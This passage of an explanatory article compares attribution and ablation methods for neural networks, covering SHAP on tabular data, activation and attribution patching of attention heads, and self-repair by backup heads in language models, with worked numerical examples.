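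A worst case over all possible networks may be a poor guide to the ones people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tables, including one of credit applications, and three sets of small images, and trained ten networks on each. The task was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two related local methods did much better on some of the tables. No method did much better than guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

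Despite the theorems, the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The theorems also don't cover linear models, which is why the LendingClub test could work. Anyone who can run the model can also try the change directly. For one feature this takes a short series of runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs for a 90 per cent chance of detecting any such response. A loan applicant usually has only a few realistic changes in mind, so trying them is the better method.

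### Reporting the removal

Each way of computing $v(S)$ defines relevance differently, so a zero score means something different under each, as *Null importance* (2026) points out. Sarpong and Commey include the choice of removal in a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, noting that interventional and conditional values agree only when the features are independent. When columns nearly duplicate each other, a ranking that doesn't state this choice is almost impossible to interpret, because the reader can't tell whether column 2's score of 0.99 comes from how the model uses that column or from the column it nearly duplicates.

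Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, want explanations to be stable when a table contains the same information twice, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. They require that, as one feature gets closer to being a copy of another, merging the pair in the explanation gives the same result as explaining a single merged feature. They report that SHAP and integrated gradients fail this requirement, and that measures of statistical dependence are more stable.

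The result depends on how one merges the two scores. Their definition deletes the copy's score. For model B, occlusion to the mean gives each column a score of 1, so deleting one leaves 1, while a single merged column would get 2. Adding the two scores would remove the discrepancy. Measures of dependence also have an easier task, because they don't need to reflect how a particular model divides its weight between duplicates. If a bank replaced model A with model B, stable scores would not show the change, which may or may not be what the reader wants.

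Scoring the two columns as a group avoids some of this. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of methods for drug discovery, warns that importance may shift between correlated biological measurements, and suggests scoring groups of features as well as varying the background data. Setting both columns to their means at once gives a group score of 2 in both model A and model B. This requires no retraining, and the resulting row, $(0, 0)$, is an ordinary one. The group score doesn't show which column would ruin the prediction if its sensor broke, so an audit also needs the scores from occluding each column separately.

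## Attention heads in a language model, where others take over

Blanking a table column leaves the other columns unchanged, but removing a part from inside a neural network can change what the later parts compute, because they depend on the outputs of earlier ones. A part can then look unimportant only because another has compensated for its removal.

*Transformer* language models split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. In each layer, several *attention heads* carry information between tokens. A head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token up to that point and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. MLP layers, which process each token separately, also add their outputs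 to the stream. At the end, the model rescales the stream and converts it into *logits*, one score for each possible next token.

*Ablation* is occlusion applied to a part of the network, such as an attention head. It replaces the part's output with zero, an average, or the output from an unrelated text, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

### Patching one part at a time

*Activation patching* takes the replacement from a run on a chosen contrasting prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Let $a$ be the part's output on the original prompt, $a'$ its output on the contrasting prompt, and $M$ the score of interest, with everything downstream recomputed. The effect of the patch is

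$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

*Attribution patching* estimates this effect from the gradient at the original output:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

This is gradient times input with $a'$ as the baseline, except that the sign is reversed because $\hat{\Delta}$ estimates the change in the score rather than its decrease.

Like single occlusion, activation patching needs a separate run for every part. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so testing each head on one pair of prompts takes 146 forward passes, two to record the outputs and 144 with patches. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all 144 heads. The saving matters more for smaller parts and larger models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat a neuron at each token as a separate part, which gives 2.7 billion to test in the 70-billion-parameter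 model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Mary, John and the backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small fills in a missing name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The right answer is "Mary". The model's score was the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

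They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly. For each head, they replaced its output with the one it produces on a sentence with three random names, and held the other heads' outputs fixed so that no other head could respond. Three heads, called *name mover heads*, stood out for raising the score. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name and copy whichever name they attend to. Two *negative name mover heads* do the reverse and lower the score.

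Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once and let the rest of the network respond. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is right but not that a name should come next. The score fell by only 5 per cent, or about 0.18.

Other heads had compensated. Wang and colleagues identified eight *backup name mover heads*, which added support for the right name. Four of them closely resembled the originals in what they attended to and copied. The negative heads also lowered the score less than before, and one of them now raised it.

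The name movers would seem to matter very little if judged by that 5 per cent. Ablating just one of them leaves even more substitutes in place, so a small effect would be no better evidence that the head does little. The experiment also shows that ablating several heads together can miss redundancy if the substitutes are not among them.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to work with parts missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

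### How much of the loss the network repairs

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less. For most prompts and layers, ablation had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution to the logits. McGrath and colleagues had expected the opposite, since ablation should harm any later computation that uses the layer's output.

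Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single heads on ordinary text. A head's *direct effect* ($DE$) is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside its influence on later parts. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablation removes all of it. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

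In several model families, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was rarely complete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A fixed correction, such as doubling every ablation score, would therefore not recover the direct effects.

Some of this repair doesn't involve a substitute at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this rescaling, the logit changes by

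$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

In an invented example, the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling raises the existing logit by 0.30 and removing the head lowers it by 0.51, so the net fall is 0.21. Rescaling has therefore repaired 0.29 of the 0.5 direct effect, although no other part took over the head's work.

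Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough. They had to cap each measurement between 0 and 100 per cent because the raw ratios were often extreme.

This kind of repair depends partly on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, rescaling amplified the remaining logits on 91 per cent of the tokens tested when the replacement came from other text, 99 per cent when it was an average and 100 per cent when it was zero. Zero ablation is therefore like covering part of an image with a badly chosen grey square. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the rescaling factor fixed during the ablation.

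Rushing and Nanda also consider a more general reason for self-repair, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, many layers each refine a running guess at the next token. If an early head doesn't do its job, the signal that the job needs doing remains in the stream, and a later head can respond to it. The backup name movers fit this account, since some of them copy names in ordinary text even when nobody has removed anything. But Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that heads with more basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to get repaired.

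Single ablation can still be useful despite self-repair. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they often stay at the top of a ranking even when ablation greatly understates their importance. Parts near the cut-off are more likely to end up on the wrong side of it.

### What the slope at the intact model leaves out

The gradient leaves the network intact, so it can avoid the repair that ablation provokes. A small model illustrates when this works. Suppose a head's output $a$ is 1 normally and 0 after ablation, and a later part adds a response $r(a)$, so that the model's output is $a + r(a)$. The head's direct effect is 1 in every row of the table. The last column gives the fall in output when both parts are set to zero.

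| Later part | Response $r(a)$ | Fall estimated from gradient | Fall when head is ablated | Fall when both are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dormant backup | $\max(0,\, 0.8 - a)$ | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Immediate backup | $1 - a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eraser | $-0.7a$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The gradient includes the responses of later parts, because the calculation runs back through all of them, but only their responses to a tiny change. The immediate backup offsets any reduction in the head's output, however small, so the gradient is zero and both measures miss the head, as with the redundant pair. The eraser cancels a fixed share of the head's output, so both measures give the right net effect. Rushing and Nanda traced some self-repair to MLP neurons that behave like the eraser, lowering the correct logit less when the head is removed.

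The dormant backup responds only when $a$ falls below 0.8. A tiny change near 1 doesn't activate it, so the gradient is the same as if there were no backup. The gradient gives the head full credit, but it doesn't reflect that the model would keep 80 per cent of its output without that head. Both measures give the backup a score of zero, since it adds nothing while the head is working.

A large gap between the gradient estimate and the ablation result may therefore indicate a dormant backup, but the estimate can also be wrong for other reasons.

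### Two ways to miss an important part

Kramár and colleagues looked for parts of a model that attribution patching ranks far too low. Many of those they found were queries and keys, which a head uses to compute its attention weights. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of the score it produces with the query. The sigmoid is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. This is the same saturation that hid the earlier letters in Hao's state-machine network.

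Suppose the score is 8 on the original prompt and −2 on the contrasting one. The attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 8 is only 0.00034, so the gradient estimate of the change is −0.0034, more than 250 times too small.

The remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this recovers the full −0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking.

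The other problem arises when a part's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, *GradDrop*, recalculates the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero. It adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the model in the example has 24 layers, dropping the later layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The score is then $(1.00 + 22 \times 0.01)/23 \approx 0.05$. This is still below the true effect of 0.10, but it makes the head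 less likely to be left off a shortlist. GradDrop takes more computation because it needs one backward pass per layer.

The evidence for this explanation is less clear-cut than the example. Kramár and colleagues checked three neurons whose ranking GradDrop had improved most. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

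The improved method, AtP\*, combines the two remedies. Kramár and colleagues use its scores to rank parts for testing with activation patching. These tests remove false positives, and patching random groups of the remaining parts gives a statistical check for important ones that scored too low.

### Curvature further down the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Write $\delta = a' - a$ for the change in the part's output and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that output. Then

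$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

The second derivatives measure curvature over the whole computation from the patched part to the score. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared this curvature with that of the neuron's own activation function. The curvature over the whole computation was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based only on the activation function's curvature made the estimates much worse.

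This doesn't contradict the finding about saturated attention, because Kramár and colleagues patched queries and keys, which feed directly into the attention weights, while Zhang and Wang patched heads and neurons. Zhang and Wang describe AtP\* as a purely local fix, but that description is unfair to GradDrop. They left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works on different parts of the model.

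Their correction adds the second-order term to the estimate. A version for large patches divides the change into several equal steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each step. The table shows the results for heads on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

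| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 18.07 | 22.34 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 12.00 | 47.48 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 2.97 | 18.03 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 3.30 | 17.26 |

In GPT-2, one correction reduced the error by a third and five steps nearly removed it. In Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubled the error, because the patch was so large that the curvature at the start poorly predicted the curvature along the rest of the path. Five steps did only slightly better than no correction. Zhang and Wang claim that one step cuts the error for heads by 72 to 90 per cent, but in their main table the reduction reaches 72 per cent for only one of fourteen combinations of model and task.

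The correction can still improve the ranking of an important head. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. This head scored 1.32, above their warning threshold of 0.3. Across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

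Compute is a harder problem. By Zhang and Wang's own count, a one-step correction takes two backward passes per head and a five-step correction takes ten, while patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. The warning score also requires the second-order term, so anyone who has computed the score already has the one-step correction.

The dormant backup shows that a more accurate estimate of ablation can still miss effects hidden by self-repair. Its response is a straight line with a kink, so the curvature at $a = 1$ is zero and a one-step correction leaves the estimate at 1. Four steps bring it down to 0.25, close to the true ablation result of 0.2, which self-repair has already reduced. Zhang and Wang measure error against single patches, so even a perfect correction would miss whatever those patches miss. For the dormant backup, the uncorrected gradient was closer to the effect of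 removing both parts.

### A few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the computation for activation patching instead. On a single prompt, the errors in the estimates for many parts tend to have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample spread evenly over the ranking and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the remaining computation to patch the parts with the largest estimates.

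They tested this on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer of up to 14,336 neurons. The average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same running time only to check the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14 to 18 per cent lower. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

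The gain may not matter to someone who only wants a shortlist, because both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The correction mainly improves the estimates for the many neurons with smaller effects.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. To estimate the average effects of attention heads over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from earlier prompts and added it to the new averages. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent in two models, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. On the name task, it raised the error by 52 per cent in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the measurements were biased because they were concentrated on heads with large estimates.

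### A robot model where the two disagree

How well the gradient approximates a patch also depends on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping in a synonym, replacing "left" with "right" or deleting the text. They then patched the attention output of selected layers in the module that generates movements and measured the change in that module's prediction error.

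Attribution patching and activation patching agreed closely in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but in $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was 0.089 and not statistically significant ($p = 0.49$). These figures imply about 60 comparisons, enough to rule out agreement close to that in GR00T N1.7. The most striking mismatches came from instructions with reversed directions, for which attribution patching gave effects close to zero in four layers where activation patching found large negative ones. Leaving out those instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain all of the disagreement.

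Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output, but they didn't test this, and the two models differ in too many ways to identify a cause. It is therefore worth patching a sample of parts exactly, including some with low scores, before relying on gradients in an unfamiliar model.

### Removing a set of heads

Gradients are the right tool for narrowing thousands or billions of parts to a shortlist. Ablating a single part then tests whether the model depends on it when all the other parts can respond to its removal. If the score barely changes, the model can do without that part, however much it normally contributes.

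Testing whether a set of heads is necessary requires ablating the whole set. GPT-2 small kept 95 per cent of its score without the three name movers, so by that test they aren't necessary. To show that a set is sufficient, researchers must ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues did this for a *circuit* of 26 heads, including the backups, and the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's score. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full score, so sufficiency doesn't show that a circuit includes all the heads that matter.

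Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the scores. If a circuit leaves out a backup head, removing the heads it backs up should lower the circuit's score more than the model's. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit and the model had similar scores. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets for which the scores differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original score of 3.56. The circuit doesn't fully describe how the model responds when heads are removed.

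Nobody can test every set of heads, because even 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets in total. A shortlist based on scores in the intact model would miss a dormant backup, which scores zero there. Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers and then measuring the direct effects of the remaining heads again. Gradients can also reveal backups after an ablation. In the small model with the dormant backup, setting the head it backs up to zero makes the backup add 0.8 to the output, and the backup's gradient times its output rises from zero to 0.8.
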